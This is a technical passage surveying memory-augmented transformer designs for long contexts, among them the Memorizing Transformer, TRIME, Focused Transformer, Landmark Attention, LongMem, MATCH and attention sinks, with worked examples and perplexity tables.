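The main model has 12 layers with eight attention heads each, and the ninth layer has the memory. Training goes through each long document in order, 512 tokens per step. The other eleven layers use ordinary attention over a local window. In the ninth layer, each head has its own store of keys and values from earlier steps, and it processes the new segment as follows:

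1. The head computes a query, a key and a value for each of the 512 tokens and attends to the local window in the usual way. Call the result $V_c$.
2. For each query, it searches the memory for the 32 keys with the highest dot products. The search is approximate and misses some of the true best matches.
3. It applies softmax to the 32 scores and adds up the 32 values in those proportions. Call the result $V_m$. Every token has its own set of 32, so eight heads retrieve 131,072 pairs per segment.
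4. It mixes the two results with a learned gate, $V=g\,V_m+(1-g)\,V_c$, where $g=\sigma(b)$ and $b$ is one learned number for each head.
5. After the step, the model appends the 512 new keys and values to the memory. If the memory is full, it drops the oldest.

A training batch contains segments of many documents. Each document has its own memory, which the model clears when the document ends, so a token never retrieves anything from another document.

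Local attention uses a relative position bias, but that bias treats all long distances alike, and Wu and colleagues left it out for the memory. This avoids the problem of distances longer than any in training. The layer then has no information about a retrieved token's position except what the token's key or value happens to reflect.

The gate is simpler than SPALM's because it is the same for every token, though Wu and colleagues note that it could easily be made to depend on the token. In their experiments, most heads came to attend almost exclusively to the memory. The weights on the 32 retrieved tokens sum to one, so a head with a gate of 0.9 takes nine tenths of its output from the memory even when none of those tokens is relevant. The local text still reaches the prediction through the other layers.

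### A lookup with numbers

Suppose a novel contains the words "Marie hid the letter in Lyon", and thousands of tokens later the model has to continue "she went back to". One head in the memory layer has learned to attend to places. Its query for "to" is (0.8, 0.6). The model scales all queries and keys to length one and multiplies their dot products by a learned factor, here 10. To keep the example small, the head retrieves the two best matches instead of 32.

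| Stored token | Key | Query · key | Times 10 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 6 | 0.119 | (0, 1) |
| hid | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0 | not retrieved | |
| the | (−1, 0) | −0.8 | −8 | not retrieved | |
| letter | (0.6, −0.8) | 0 | 0 | not retrieved | |
| in | (0, −1) | −0.6 | −6 | not retrieved | |
| Lyon | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 8 | 0.881 | (1, 0) |

The memory's output is (0.881, 0.119). If local attention gives (0.2, 0.4) and the gate is 0.75, the head's output is (0.711, 0.189), most of which comes from "Lyon".

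Leaving out the other four tokens hardly matters here, since together they would have received less than 0.1% of the weight. In a large memory it matters a great deal. Add 65,000 irrelevant tokens that score 0, like "hid". Each would receive a tiny weight in a softmax over the whole memory, but together they would take about 95% of it, leaving "Lyon" with 4%. Retrieval limits the number of tokens that can share the weight, so it can reduce noise as well as computation. (A model trained with attention to everything could compensate by learning a larger scaling factor.)

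### Why the memory gets no gradient

Wu and colleagues treat the stored keys and values as constants, for the same reason that Transformer-XL applies a stop-gradient to its stored states.

Transformer-XL stores hidden states, so reading them still trains the key and value matrices. A Memorizing Transformer stores the keys and values themselves, so reading them trains the queries, the gate and the layers above, but the key and value matrices learn only from local attention. Since local attention contributes only a share $1-g$ of a head's output, a head that relies almost entirely on the memory gets little training signal for the keys it stores.

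The search loses information too. If the useful token is the 33rd best match, it has no effect on the output, so training gets no signal that it should have ranked higher.

### Stale memory

Training changes the weights at every step, but the stored keys and values stay the same. At 512 tokens per step, a memory of 8,192 tokens spans 16 steps, one of 65,536 spans 128, and one of 262,144 spans 512. A new query is compared with keys that older versions of the model computed, so the match between them may be poor. Wu and colleagues call such entries stale. The problem occurs only during training, because the weights are fixed afterward.

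Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Batch Memory for Embedding Learning*, had measured this kind of drift in an image-recognition network. They computed the vector for the same image $x$ at two points in training, $\Delta t$ steps apart, and took the squared distance between the results:

$$D(x,t;\Delta t)=\lVert f(x;\theta^{t})-f(x;\theta^{t-\Delta t})\rVert^2$$

The drift over 10 steps was small throughout training. The drift over 100 or 1,000 steps was large at first, but became fairly stable after about 3,000 training steps and slowed further when the learning rate fell. The paper's method trains the network for 1,000 steps before it starts to use stored vectors.

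Wu and colleagues found something similar in language models. Training from scratch with a large memory sometimes gave worse results than starting with a memory of 8,192 tokens and enlarging it later. They suspected staleness but did not isolate it as the cause.

To reduce the problem, they normalise keys and queries, which means scaling each vector to length one. Henry, Dachapally and colleagues (2020), in *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers*, introduced the technique for machine translation, to stop large dot products from giving one token nearly all the weight. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 760, 752 and 750 give the first token 99.96%, although the three numbers are within about 1% of each other. After normalisation, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between the vectors and lies between −1 and 1. That range is too narrow for softmax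 to ignore irrelevant tokens, which is why the formula needs a learned scaling factor:

$$\text{score}_{ij}=s\,\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\lVert q_i\rVert\,\lVert k_j\rVert}$$

Normalisation also gives old and new keys in the memory the same length. Suppose that training has made keys 50% longer since the model stored "Lyon". Without normalisation, a newer token whose key points in the same direction would score 12 where "Lyon" scores 8, and would get 98% of their combined attention weight. Normalisation prevents this, but it doesn't correct changes in direction, so the keys can still be stale. Many recent open language models normalise queries and keys, according to *SwiftQK* (2026), though the purpose is to keep attention scores stable in larger models with longer inputs.

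Another remedy is to freeze the part of the model that produces the memory. In *Augmenting Language Models with Long-Term Memory*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) built LongMem by freezing a trained language model, storing the keys and values from one of its layers, and training a smaller network beside it to retrieve and use them. For comparison, they added a Memorizing Transformer layer to the same base model and trained it on the same number of tokens. On books of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, the base model had a perplexity of 24.39, the Memorizing Transformer 23.56 and LongMem 23.01. But LongMem had 558 million parameters, compared with 407 million, so we can't attribute the whole difference to fresher memories.

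### Results on five kinds of text

Wu and colleagues trained their models on mathematical papers, books (PG-19), long web pages (C4), computer code from GitHub, and formal proofs written for the proof assistant Isabelle. Some models also had a Transformer-XL cache, which held the keys and values of the previous segment in every layer. The numbers are perplexities:

| Segment | Transformer-XL cache | Memory | Maths papers | Books | Web pages | Code | Proofs |
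|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | None | None | 3.29 | 13.71 | 17.20 | 3.05 | 3.09 |
| 2,048 | None | None | 2.69 | 12.37 | 14.81 | 2.22 | 2.39 |
| 512 | 512 | None | 2.67 | 12.34 | 15.38 | 2.26 | 2.46 |
| 2,048 | 2,048 | None | 2.42 | 11.88 | 14.03 | 2.10 | 2.16 |
| 512 | None | 1,536 | 2.61 | 12.50 | 14.97 | 2.20 | 2.33 |
| 512 | None | 8,192 | 2.49 | 12.29 | 14.42 | 2.09 | 2.19 |
| 512 | 512 | 8,192 | 2.37 | 11.93 | 14.04 | 2.03 | 2.08 |
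| 512 | 512 | 65,000 | 2.31 | 11.62 | 14.04 | 1.87 | 2.06 |
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 2.33 | 11.84 | 13.80 | 1.98 | 2.06 |
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 65,000 | 2.26 | 11.37 | 13.64 | 1.80 | 1.99 |

The memory lowered perplexity on every dataset. For the model with 512-token segments and a Transformer-XL cache, adding 65,000 tokens of memory lowered perplexity by 17% on code, 16% on proofs, 13% on maths papers, 9% on web pages and 6% on books. Code and mathematics may have benefited more because they often reuse names defined much earlier. On web pages, this model did no better with 65,000 tokens of memory than with 8,192, probably because few pages were long enough to fill the larger memory.

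The Transformer-XL with 2,048-token segments is the strongest model without a memory. Its 12 layers could in principle relay information from about 25,000 tokens back. Adding a memory of only 8,192 tokens still lowered its perplexity on maths papers from 2.42 to 2.33, so direct lookup improved predictions in a way that the relay did not. On books, the same memory lowered perplexity only from 11.88 to 11.84.

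### One layer with a memory against a longer window in every layer

A model with 512-token segments and a memory of 1,536 tokens can attend to 2,048 tokens in one layer and 512 in the others. Wu and colleagues compared it with a plain transformer that has a 2,048-token window in all twelve layers. The memory model was slightly better on maths papers, code and proofs, and slightly worse on books and web pages. They found this surprising, because no gradients flow into the memory and only one layer uses it.

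Their explanation is that the lower layers of a transformer don't necessarily need distant text, which fits the placement experiments of Rae and Razavi. Newer evidence also supports this explanation. *HiCI* (2026) gives every layer a few vectors that summarise the wider context. Depending on the configuration, the lowest eight layers directed between 1% and 8% of their attention to these vectors, and the highest eight between 6% and 26%, although the training didn't prescribe this difference.

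Fragmentation probably also accounts for part of the result. Neither model has a Transformer-XL cache, and although both have the same maximum reach, the one with the memory comes closer to it on most tokens. In the plain transformer, the average token can attend to about 1,024 predecessors, and the first token of each segment can attend to none. In the model with the memory, once the memory is full, the average token can attend to 1,792 predecessors in the memory layer, and the first token of a segment can attend to 1,536.

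The rows with a Transformer-XL cache are a fairer comparison in this respect, since no token at the start of a segment lacks context. In those rows, 512-token segments with a memory of 8,192 tokens did about as well as 2,048-token segments without a memory, again better on three datasets and slightly worse on two. This memory was much larger than the 1,536-token one, which is consistent with fragmentation having helped the smaller memory. Wu and colleagues' table has no row with both a 1,536-token memory and a cache, which would have settled whether fragmentation helped.

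### Which layer, and how many matches?

Wu and colleagues tested the memory at different layers of the 12-layer model on maths papers, with a Transformer-XL cache and 8,192 tokens of memory. Without the memory, perplexity was 2.67.

| Layer with the memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.40 |
| 6 | 2.36 |
| 9 | 2.37 |
| 12 | 2.43 |

The memory worked best in the middle of the stack, but even the worst position kept about three quarters of the improvement. Across three training runs with different random seeds, perplexity had a standard deviation of 0.005 with the memory and 0.01 without it. The difference between layers 6 and 9 may therefore be chance, but the disadvantage of layer 12 is probably real. Layer 12 is the last attention layer, so the model has little opportunity to combine what it retrieves there with the rest of the text.

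The good result for layer 3 seems at odds with Rae and Razavi, who found that long memories in the lowest layers helped little. But layer 3 is a quarter of the way up a 12-layer stack, while Rae and Razavi added long memories starting from the bottom layer. Their low layers also attended to the whole memory instead of a few good matches.

A second memory layer brought no further benefit. Retrieving more tokens barely helped: perplexity was 2.38 with 32 matches per query and 2.37 with 128 or 256. Most of the useful information in a memory of 8,192 tokens was evidently in a few dozen matches per head, at least for predicting the next token of a maths paper.

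### Larger memories and larger models

To test still larger memories, Wu and colleagues took models trained on maths papers with a smaller memory and trained them for another 20,000 steps with a larger one:

| Segment | Memory at first | Memory afterwards | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8,192 | Unchanged | 2.37 |
| 512 | 8,192 | 65,000 | 2.32 |
| 512 | 8,192 | 131,000 | 2.30 |
| 512 | 8,192 | 262,000 | 2.26 |
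| 2,048 | 65,000 | Unchanged | 2.26 |
| 2,048 | 65,000 | 131,000 | 2.23 |
| 2,048 | 65,000 | 262,000 | 2.21 |

Perplexity was still falling when the memory reached 262,000 tokens, but each added token helped much less than the first ones. For the model with 512-token segments, the first 8,192 tokens of memory lowered perplexity by 11%, and making the memory 32 times as large lowered it by another 5%. Enlarging the memory to 65,000 tokens after training gave a perplexity of 2.32, almost the same as the 2.31 of a model that had 65,000 from the start. At least on this dataset, the staleness of a memory that large did no visible harm.

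The benefit persisted in larger models. Wu and colleagues trained transformers of up to 8 billion parameters on maths papers, with a window of 2,048 tokens, and found that a model with an 8,192-token memory could match the perplexity of a plain transformer with five times as many parameters. The ratio may differ for other kinds of text, and is presumably much smaller for books, which gain far less from a memory than maths papers do.

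A model can also learn to use a memory after pretraining. Wu and colleagues added a memory to a pretrained transformer with a billion parameters and continued training it. After 20,000 steps, about 4% of the pretraining time, the model had closed 85% of the gap between it and a model trained with a memory from the start, and after 100,000 steps it had closed the gap completely.

The memory slightly improved text prediction, but it did not help with every task. Wang, Dong and colleagues tested their Memorizing Transformer on classifying short texts, with 20 labelled examples in the prompt and another 2,000 in memory. Its average accuracy was 58.6%, compared with 58.7% for the base model, which had the same 20 examples and no memory. LongMem reached 66.7% with the same examples in memory, so they did contain useful information that the Memorizing Transformer failed to use.

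## How is a model trained to find the right memories among many wrong ones?

The Memorizing Transformer failed to use its 2,000 stored examples, which shows that a model has to pick out the few keys that matter as well as store the right text. Picking them out gets harder as the memory grows.

### How irrelevant keys crowd out the right one

Suppose one stored key is relevant to a query and scores 8, while $n$ irrelevant keys score 0. A softmax over all of them gives the relevant key $e^8/(e^8+n)$ of the attention. To keep half of the attention, the relevant key needs a score of $\ln n$.

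| Irrelevant keys | Share of the relevant key | Score needed for half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96.8% | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 74.9% | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 23.0% | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 2.9% | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 13.8 |

Retrieving only the best $k$ matches excludes most irrelevant keys, but the right key has to be among those $k$. If one irrelevant key in a thousand outscores the right key, a memory of 8,192 tokens contains about eight such keys, so a search for 32 matches still finds the right one. A memory of 65,536 tokens contains about 66, so the same search will usually miss it.

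In *Focused Transformer*, Tworkowski, Staniszewski and colleagues (2023) let one layer of an ordinary transformer attend to the previous segment of the current document and to segments from $d-1$ unrelated documents. The current document received about $1/d$ of the attention that went to these segments, no more than any of the others. With 64 documents, that is less than 2%. They call this the distraction issue and attribute it to standard training, in which a layer never has to tell one document's keys from another's and so doesn't learn to separate them.

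Gradients can push them apart if they reach the keys. Write $s_j$ for the score of key $j$, $a_j$ for its attention weight, $o=\sum_j a_jv_j$ for the output and $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. Then

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial s_j}=a_j\;g\cdot(v_j-o)$$

Training raises a key's score if its value would reduce the loss more than the current mixture of values does, and lowers the score if its value would do worse. The score depends on both the query and the key, but a Memorizing Transformer treats its stored keys as constants, so training can correct a bad match only by changing the query.

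### TRIME: memories from the same batch

Zhong, Lei and Chen (2022), in *Training Language Models with Memory Augmentation*, made the memory part of the training loss. Their method, TRIME, works on the model's output, like the continuous cache and the kNN language model. It stores the same kind of pairs, a context vector $g(c_j)$ and the next token $x_j$, but uses them during training as well. The probability of the next token is:

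$$p(w\mid c)\propto\exp\big(E_w\cdot f(c)\big)+\sum_{j:\,x_j=w}\exp\Big(\frac{g(c)\cdot g(c_j)}{\sqrt d}\Big)$$

Here $f(c)$ is the final hidden state, $E_w$ is the output embedding of token $w$, and $g(c)$ is a vector from inside the last layer. The loss is still the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability.

Suppose the correct token is "Lyon", and the first term is 1 for "Lyon" and sums to 100 over all tokens. Without a memory, the probability of "Lyon" is 1%. If the stored contexts that preceded "Lyon" add 30 and those that preceded other tokens add 20, the probability rises to 31/150, or about 21%. Training can raise it further by making the current context more similar to those that preceded "Lyon" and less similar to the rest. This is a form of contrastive learning, which trains vectors by pulling matching pairs together and pushing mismatched pairs apart.

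TRIME takes its memory entries from the same training batch as the text being predicted. The model has just computed them with its current weights, so they are never stale, and gradients can flow into them. This adds almost no computation to training, though Zhong and colleagues had to use the ordinary loss for the first 5% of updates because training was otherwise unstable.

A training batch is far smaller than the memory used at test time, so its contents have to resemble what the model will later search. To prepare a model for long documents, Zhong and colleagues put consecutive segments of the same document in one batch. To prepare it for a memory that holds the whole training set, they grouped segments that share many words, which supplies plausible wrong answers. They also hid the current segment's own entries 90% of the time, because otherwise the model relied on them and ignored the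 other segments.

On WikiText-103, a transformer with 247 million parameters had a perplexity of 18.70. Adding a continuous cache lowered it to 18.26, and training with TRIME on the current segment alone lowered it to 17.76. When the training set served as the store, a kNN language model with a continuous cache reached a perplexity of 16.23, and TRIME reached 15.41.

The choice of training batch made a large difference. On the development set, adding the large store worsened the score of a model trained only with entries from its own segment, from 17.10 to 17.40. The same store improved the score of a model trained on groups of similar segments from 17.80 to 15.51.

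Training helped less on long documents. A model with 150 million parameters and segments of only 150 tokens had a perplexity of 25.87. Adding a cache of earlier text without special training lowered this to 23.59, and TRIME, with 15,000 tokens of memory, lowered it to 22.66. The cache alone therefore achieved about 70% of TRIME's improvement.

### Focused Transformer: keys from other documents

The Focused Transformer applies the same idea inside an attention layer. Its memory holds the keys and values of individual tokens, as in a Memorizing Transformer, and each query retrieves the 128 best matches. It uses a single softmax over the retrieved and local tokens instead of a gate, and Tworkowski and colleagues found this equally effective.

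Training doesn't use this memory. Each batch contains segments from many documents, and in the memory layer every token attends to its own segment, the previous segment of its document, and the previous segments of $d-1$ other documents. The loss is ordinary next-token prediction. The values from an unrelated document rarely help predict the next word, so the gradient lowers the scores of that document's keys. The gradient also reaches the keys themselves, because the model computes all these segments anew at each step.

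The number of documents, $d$, has to grow gradually. When $d$ was large from the start, the model tended to ignore the previous segment, so Tworkowski and colleagues usually began with at most 8 documents and later switched to 64 or more.

They tested the method on a 184-million-parameter transformer that had trained for 100,000 steps on web pages with a window of 1,000 tokens. From this checkpoint they trained three models for another 10,000 steps and measured perplexity on other kinds of text:

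| Model | Context in the test | Code | Proofs | Maths papers | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | 2,000 | 6.85 | 5.76 | 8.21 | 23.57 |
| Memorizing Transformer | 2,000 | 8.10 | 7.34 | 9.39 | 24.03 |
| Memorizing Transformer | 64,000 | 7.26 | 6.64 | 8.60 | 23.24 |
| Focused Transformer | 2,000 | 6.72 | 5.63 | 8.17 | 23.74 |
| Focused Transformer | 64,000 | 5.32 | 4.44 | 6.81 | 22.65 |

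The Focused Transformer's large lead over the Memorizing Transformer depends on this set-up, because a Memorizing Transformer needs long documents to learn from and few web pages are long. When Tworkowski and colleagues trained both designs on maths papers for 500,000 steps, the best Focused Transformer reached 2.148 and the best Memorizing Transformer 2.164, a difference of less than 1%.

Two experiments separate the effect of letting gradients into the keys from the effect of training with other documents. With no other documents in training and only the previous segment in memory, the Focused Transformer had a perplexity of 14.18 on books and the Memorizing Transformer had 14.68, so the gradients helped by themselves. In the second experiment, the memory contained many books at once. A model trained without other documents got much worse as the memory grew, but the perplexity of a model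 trained with them rose by only 0.18 as the memory grew to more than 500,000 tokens.

The method can work with a very large memory when the relevant key is unmistakable. In an artificial task, a small model learned to look up entries in a list of random codes by training on sequences of 512 tokens. It was still more than 92% accurate with 16 million tokens in memory, whereas an ordinary transformer failed at 16,000.

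Tworkowski and colleagues also adapted OpenLLaMA, an open model with a window of 2,000 tokens that had been trained on a trillion tokens. They trained the 3-billion-parameter version on 10 billion more, with three of its layers attending to the memory. The result, LongLLaMA, found a number hidden in repetitive filler 94.5% of the time when the input was 100,000 tokens long and 73% of the time at 256,000. It attended to the whole memory instead of retrieving a few matches, so these scores reflect the training and not retrieval.

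### Landmark Attention: one token that opens a block

Searching among fewer candidates also reduces the competition. *Random-Access Infinite Context Length for Transformers* (Mohtashami and Jaggi, 2023) divides the text into blocks of 50 tokens and inserts a special token, called a landmark, after each block. Every layer stores the keys and values of all tokens, but it compares a query only with the landmarks and then retrieves the whole blocks for the few that match best.

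The model has to learn to make a landmark's key represent its block. Mohtashami and Jaggi achieve this by changing the softmax. For a token $j$ in an earlier block $B$ with landmark $\ell$, the weight is a product:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{i\ell}}}{\sum_{m\in\text{own block and landmarks}}e^{s_{im}}}\cdot\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\in B}e^{s_{im}}}$$

The left-hand factor is the share of attention that the block receives, and the right-hand factor divides that share among the block's tokens. For example, suppose a query scores 2 on block A's landmark, 0 on block B's landmark, and 0 on each of two tokens in the query's own block. Block A receives 71% of the attention, and block B and the two tokens receive 10% each. If block A contains two tokens, which score 3 and 0, the first gets 95% of the block's share, or 68% of the total.

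An irrelevant block can't gain attention weight by having more tokens. In the earlier example, 65,000 irrelevant tokens left the right key with about 4% of the attention. Grouped into blocks, those tokens have only 1,300 landmarks, and a landmark that scores 8 higher than the others keeps 70% of the attention. But one key has to represent everything in its block. If the landmark's key doesn't capture a detail, a query for that detail won't retrieve the block, even if it would have closely matched the token itself.

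The landmarks also compete with the local tokens for attention, so the model can ignore the memory when nothing in it is relevant. Mohtashami and Jaggi contrast this with the Memorizing Transformer, whose gate stays the same for every token.

The loss is again ordinary next-token prediction, and training needs no memory, only windows of 512 tokens that contain landmarks. On books, a model with a local window of 250 tokens and two retrieved blocks had a perplexity of 16.23. It attended to 360 tokens at a time. A plain transformer scored 16.76 with a window of 360 and 16.12 with one of 512. On longer stretches of text, Transformer-XL remained slightly ahead:

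| Length of text | Landmark Attention, four blocks | Transformer-XL |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 14.92 | 14.72 |
| 4,096 | 14.72 | 14.55 |

The Landmark model attended to slightly fewer tokens than Transformer-XL, about 460 compared with 512. It could retrieve any earlier block, but this did not make up for whatever Transformer-XL gained from its recurrence.

Direct access matters more when the task is to find a specific detail. Mohtashami and Jaggi trained Meta's LLaMA 7B with landmarks for 15,000 steps on windows of 512 tokens. The model could then find a hidden number in texts of up to 32,000 tokens with high accuracy, while the original model failed completely on texts slightly longer than its 2,048-token window.

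### LongMem: a fixed writer and a trained reader

LongMem leaves the keys as they are and trains only the part of the model that reads them. The frozen language model has 24 layers, and the memory stores the keys and values from the 18th. The smaller network that reads them, which Wang and colleagues call the SideNet, has 12 layers. Each of its layers starts as a copy of every second layer of the frozen model and also receives what the frozen model computed at the same depth:

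$$H^{\,l}_{\text{side}}=f_l\big(H^{\,l-1}_{\text{side}}\big)+\big(H^{\,2l}_{\text{frozen}}-H^{\,2l-2}_{\text{frozen}}\big)$$

One layer of the SideNet searches the memory. Freezing the model that writes the memories keeps them from going stale, but it also rules out the training that the Focused Transformer relies on, which makes the keys easier to tell apart.

LongMem retrieves memories in chunks of four consecutive tokens. It averages the keys in each chunk, compares each query with the averages, and retrieves 16 chunks. The SideNet is trained on 26 billion tokens with the ordinary next-token loss. Wang and colleagues tested the result on ChapterBreak, which requires a model to distinguish the true beginning of a book's next chapter from other passages in the same book. With up to 8,000 tokens of earlier text, LongMem's accuracy was 40.5%, compared with 28.7% for the Memorizing Transformer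 built on the same base model and 18.4% for the base model itself, which has a window of 1,000 tokens.

Distraction also affected LongMem. On books averaging between 8,000 and 50,000 tokens, a memory of 16,000 tokens gave better perplexity than one of 65,000. Empty slots could not have worsened perplexity, so the extra entries must have contained text that the search retrieved by mistake. Wang and colleagues recommend matching the memory size to the length of the documents.

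*MemLong* (2024) divides a single model in a similar way. The lower layers are frozen, and the last of them writes to the memory. The upper layers are trained to use what the model retrieves. The memory stores each chunk's keys and values with a separate representation of its text, and the model searches by comparing the current chunk's text with these representations.

A search for similar text can return text that is not relevant. *Knowledge Graph Enhanced Memory-Augmented Retrieval for Long Context Modeling* (Alselwi, Suleiman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer whose 47th message says that a printer is showing the same error as at the beginning. Such a search may find any message about printer errors, including ones about other faults. The paper's system, KGERMAR, builds on MemLong and on ERMAR, an intermediate design from 2025. As it reads, it extracts people, objects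 and the relations between them, and stores them as a graph.

KGERMAR searches three memories, which hold the keys and values of tokens, representations of 256-token chunks, and representations of the entities in the graph. It ranks the results by a weighted sum of three similarities, with learned weights. Training adds three further terms to the next-token loss: one for predicting links in the graph, one for keeping the graph and text representations of an entity close, and one for retrieval itself:

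$$\text{loss}_{\text{retrieval}}=\sum\max\big(0,\;0.1+\text{score}(q,r^-)-\text{score}(q,r^+)\big)$$

This term is zero once the relevant item $r^+$ outscores the irrelevant item $r^-$ by at least 0.1. Alselwi and colleagues trained small matrices added to OpenLLaMA-3B on 84,700 examples.

On WikiText-103, with 16,000 tokens of text, KGERMAR's perplexity was 7.14 and ERMAR's was 7.80, an improvement of 8.5%. With only 1,000 tokens, KGERMAR's perplexity was already 8% lower, at 7.74 compared with 8.42, so most of the gain can't come from finding distant text. In a separate test on classifying short texts, raising the number of examples in memory from 4 to 18 didn't change KGERMAR's accuracy on any of the five tasks. Alselwi and colleagues interpret this as stability, but it could equally mean that the model didn't use the additional examples.

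### MATCH: a separate search engine

All these designs except MemLong and KGERMAR use the model's own vectors to search. *MATCH* (Ma, Lo and colleagues, 2026) uses existing retrieval models for the search and trains the language model only to use the results. The language model it starts with has a sliding window in some or all layers. A small retrieval model compares the most recent text with earlier chunks of 128 tokens, and during decoding a larger one reranks the candidates. The windowed layers can then attend to the best four or eight chunks as well as their local window.

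For decoding, MATCH stores the original text of the earlier chunks instead of their keys and values. It recomputes the keys and values of the retrieved chunks and reuses them for a stretch of new tokens. The training is extensive, with about 68 billion tokens of continued pretraining to adapt the layers to text from outside their window.

Ma and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with sliding windows in 80% of its layers on LongBench, a collection of tasks on long texts. The average score was 34.2 without retrieval and 37.0 with eight chunks retrieved by MATCH. Putting the same chunks into the prompt as ordinary text gave 36.4. Nearly all of MATCH's gain came from artificial tasks that involve finding or counting passages, where the score rose from 12.7 to 26.0. Question answering improved by about one point, and summaries got slightly worse.

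Wrong memories again lowered scores. When Ma and colleagues replaced the retrieved chunks with random ones, the average fell to 32.8, below the score without retrieval. In needle tests with a single hidden fact in 128,000 tokens of text, Qwen3 scored 47.0 without MATCH, 80.7 with four chunks and 71.0 with eight. These needle scores may overstate how well the method works, because the training data included 1.5 billion tokens of similar tasks. That data also included NarrativeQA, one of the LongBench tasks.

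### Comparisons with long-window models

Most of these results compare a model that has an external memory with one that has a different memory or a short context window. A harder test is whether it beats a model that has no external memory but a longer context window.

In the cleanest such comparison, Tworkowski and colleagues trained two copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens with a context of 4,000 tokens, one with their method, the Focused Transformer, and one in the ordinary way. Given as many labelled examples as would fit in 4,000 tokens, the Focused Transformer classified 60.9% of questions correctly and the ordinary model 57.2%. At 8,000 tokens, which the ordinary model could not process, the Focused Transformer reached 62.5%. The advantage is real, but an 8,000-token window is tiny by present standards. On questions about research papers at 8,000 tokens, LongLLaMA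 3B scored 26.6, below the 28.8 scored by LongChat 7B, a larger model trained for long windows.

TRIME's long-document version did less well against long-range attention. On enwik8 it scored 1.05 bits per character, while Longformer, a similarly sized model with sparse attention, scored 1.00.

For the MemLong family, Alselwi and colleagues give perplexities at 16,000 tokens alongside two long-window models:

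| Model | Parameters | Books | Mathematical text | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemLong | 3 billion | 9.64 | 2.99 | 7.99 |
| ERMAR | 3 billion | 9.81 | 3.18 | 7.80 |
| KGERMAR | 3 billion | 9.75 | 3.17 | 7.14 |
| Phi-3, 128,000-token window | About 3 billion | 9.65 | 3.08 | 7.20 |
| LongLoRA, 32,000-token window | 7 billion | 7.62 | 2.60 | 5.47 |

The memory models perform about as well as Phi-3, which needed two GPUs at this length. LongLoRA performs far better, but it is more than twice as large. The models don't all split text into tokens the same way, so only large differences between families are meaningful. The two successors outperformed MemLong only on WikiText-103.

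Neither Landmark Attention nor LongMem includes a comparable test. Mohtashami and Jaggi did not train a plain transformer with a window of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. Wang and colleagues cite ChapterBreak scores of 24% to 28% for models with windows of up to 8,000 tokens, but those models differ from LongMem in size and training data.

Ma and colleagues compared MATCH with full attention on tiny two-layer models, where both recalled pairs of symbols almost perfectly in sequences of up to 512 tokens. They report no LongBench or needle scores for Qwen3 with full attention in every layer. On Qwen3, they compared MATCH with FlexPrefill, which skips part of the attention computation and needs no training. MATCH, with windows in half of the layers, scored 43.4 on LongBench, and FlexPrefill scored 38.2. But in needle tests at 32,000 tokens, FlexPrefill found 98.3% of single facts and MATCH found 93.0%.

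## Can a memory be added to a finished model without retraining?

The continuous cache works with a finished language model, but it only adjusts the final prediction. The designs that put a memory inside a layer all require training, either of the whole model, a separate reader beside it or a few added matrices. The training takes computing time and suitable long documents, and it can change how the model behaves on short text.

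A finished model's queries already find the right keys within its context window, and they can also search saved keys and values from earlier text if the method handles two problems. Trained transformers work poorly at distances longer than any in training, and many of their attention heads depend on the first few tokens of the text. Methods that handle both problems can retrieve facts from far beyond the trained window, but they help much less with other tasks.

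### Positions outside the trained range

Klett and Ahle (2024), in *Extended Mind Transformers*, tested Llama-2-7B, which has a window of about 4,000 tokens, on increasingly long stretches of Wikipedia. Its perplexity was 10.1 with 4,608 tokens of input and 49.7 with 6,656. When the input was cut to the most recent tokens that fit in the window, perplexity at those two lengths was 6.3 and 6.4. The extra text should have lowered perplexity, so the increase came from the unfamiliar distances between tokens or the number of keys.

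The usual remedy is to give distant tokens false positions. For example, software can re-rotate a stored key so that a token from 500,000 tokens ago appears to be 5,000 tokens back.

### Attention sinks

The second problem appears when software drops the oldest keys and values to keep the cache small. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, ran Llama-2-13B over a book of 65,000 tokens with only the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache. Perplexity was 5,158, but it fell to 5.40 when the cache held the first four tokens of the book and the latest 1,020. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

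Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when no token is relevant, so heads learn to put the unused attention on the earliest tokens, which every later token can attend to. Xiao, Tian and colleagues call these tokens attention sinks. In Llama-2-7B, the first of 4,096 tokens often received more than half of the attention in every layer except the lowest two.

Suppose a sink scores 6 on some query and 100 other tokens score 0. The sink gets 80% of the attention and each of the others gets 0.2%. If the sink's value vector is small, the head adds almost nothing to the hidden state, which is the right result when nothing is relevant. Without the sink, each of the other tokens gets 1% of the attention, five times as much as before, and the head adds an average of irrelevant values to the hidden state.

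Llama-2-7B needed about four sinks, while one was enough for most of the other models. Xiao, Tian and colleagues suspected that models use several tokens as sinks when their training texts don't all begin with the same token. When they trained a small model with a special token at the start of every text, that token alone was enough.

### Fluent text without a memory

Xiao, Tian and colleagues built StreamingLLM on this finding. It keeps the first four tokens and a local window, and drops everything in between. It numbers tokens by their place in the cache. If the cache holds tokens 0 to 3 and 6 to 8, and the model is about to process token 9, the eight tokens get positions 0 to 7. The distance between tokens never exceeds the size of the cache, so perplexity stayed stable over 4 million tokens of books. StreamingLLM was up to 22 times as fast per token as recomputing the whole window.

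But the model can't answer questions about the text it has dropped. Xiao, Tian and colleagues tested this with a stream of short lines and regular questions about earlier ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from a Llama-2-7B with a 32,000-token window:

| Distance to the answer (tokens) | Cache of 2,048 | Cache of 4,096 | Cache of 8,192 | Cache of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
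| 460 | 85.8 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 77.7 |
| 1,840 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 76.4 | 73.8 |
| 2,300 | 0 | 61.6 | 50.1 | 40.5 |
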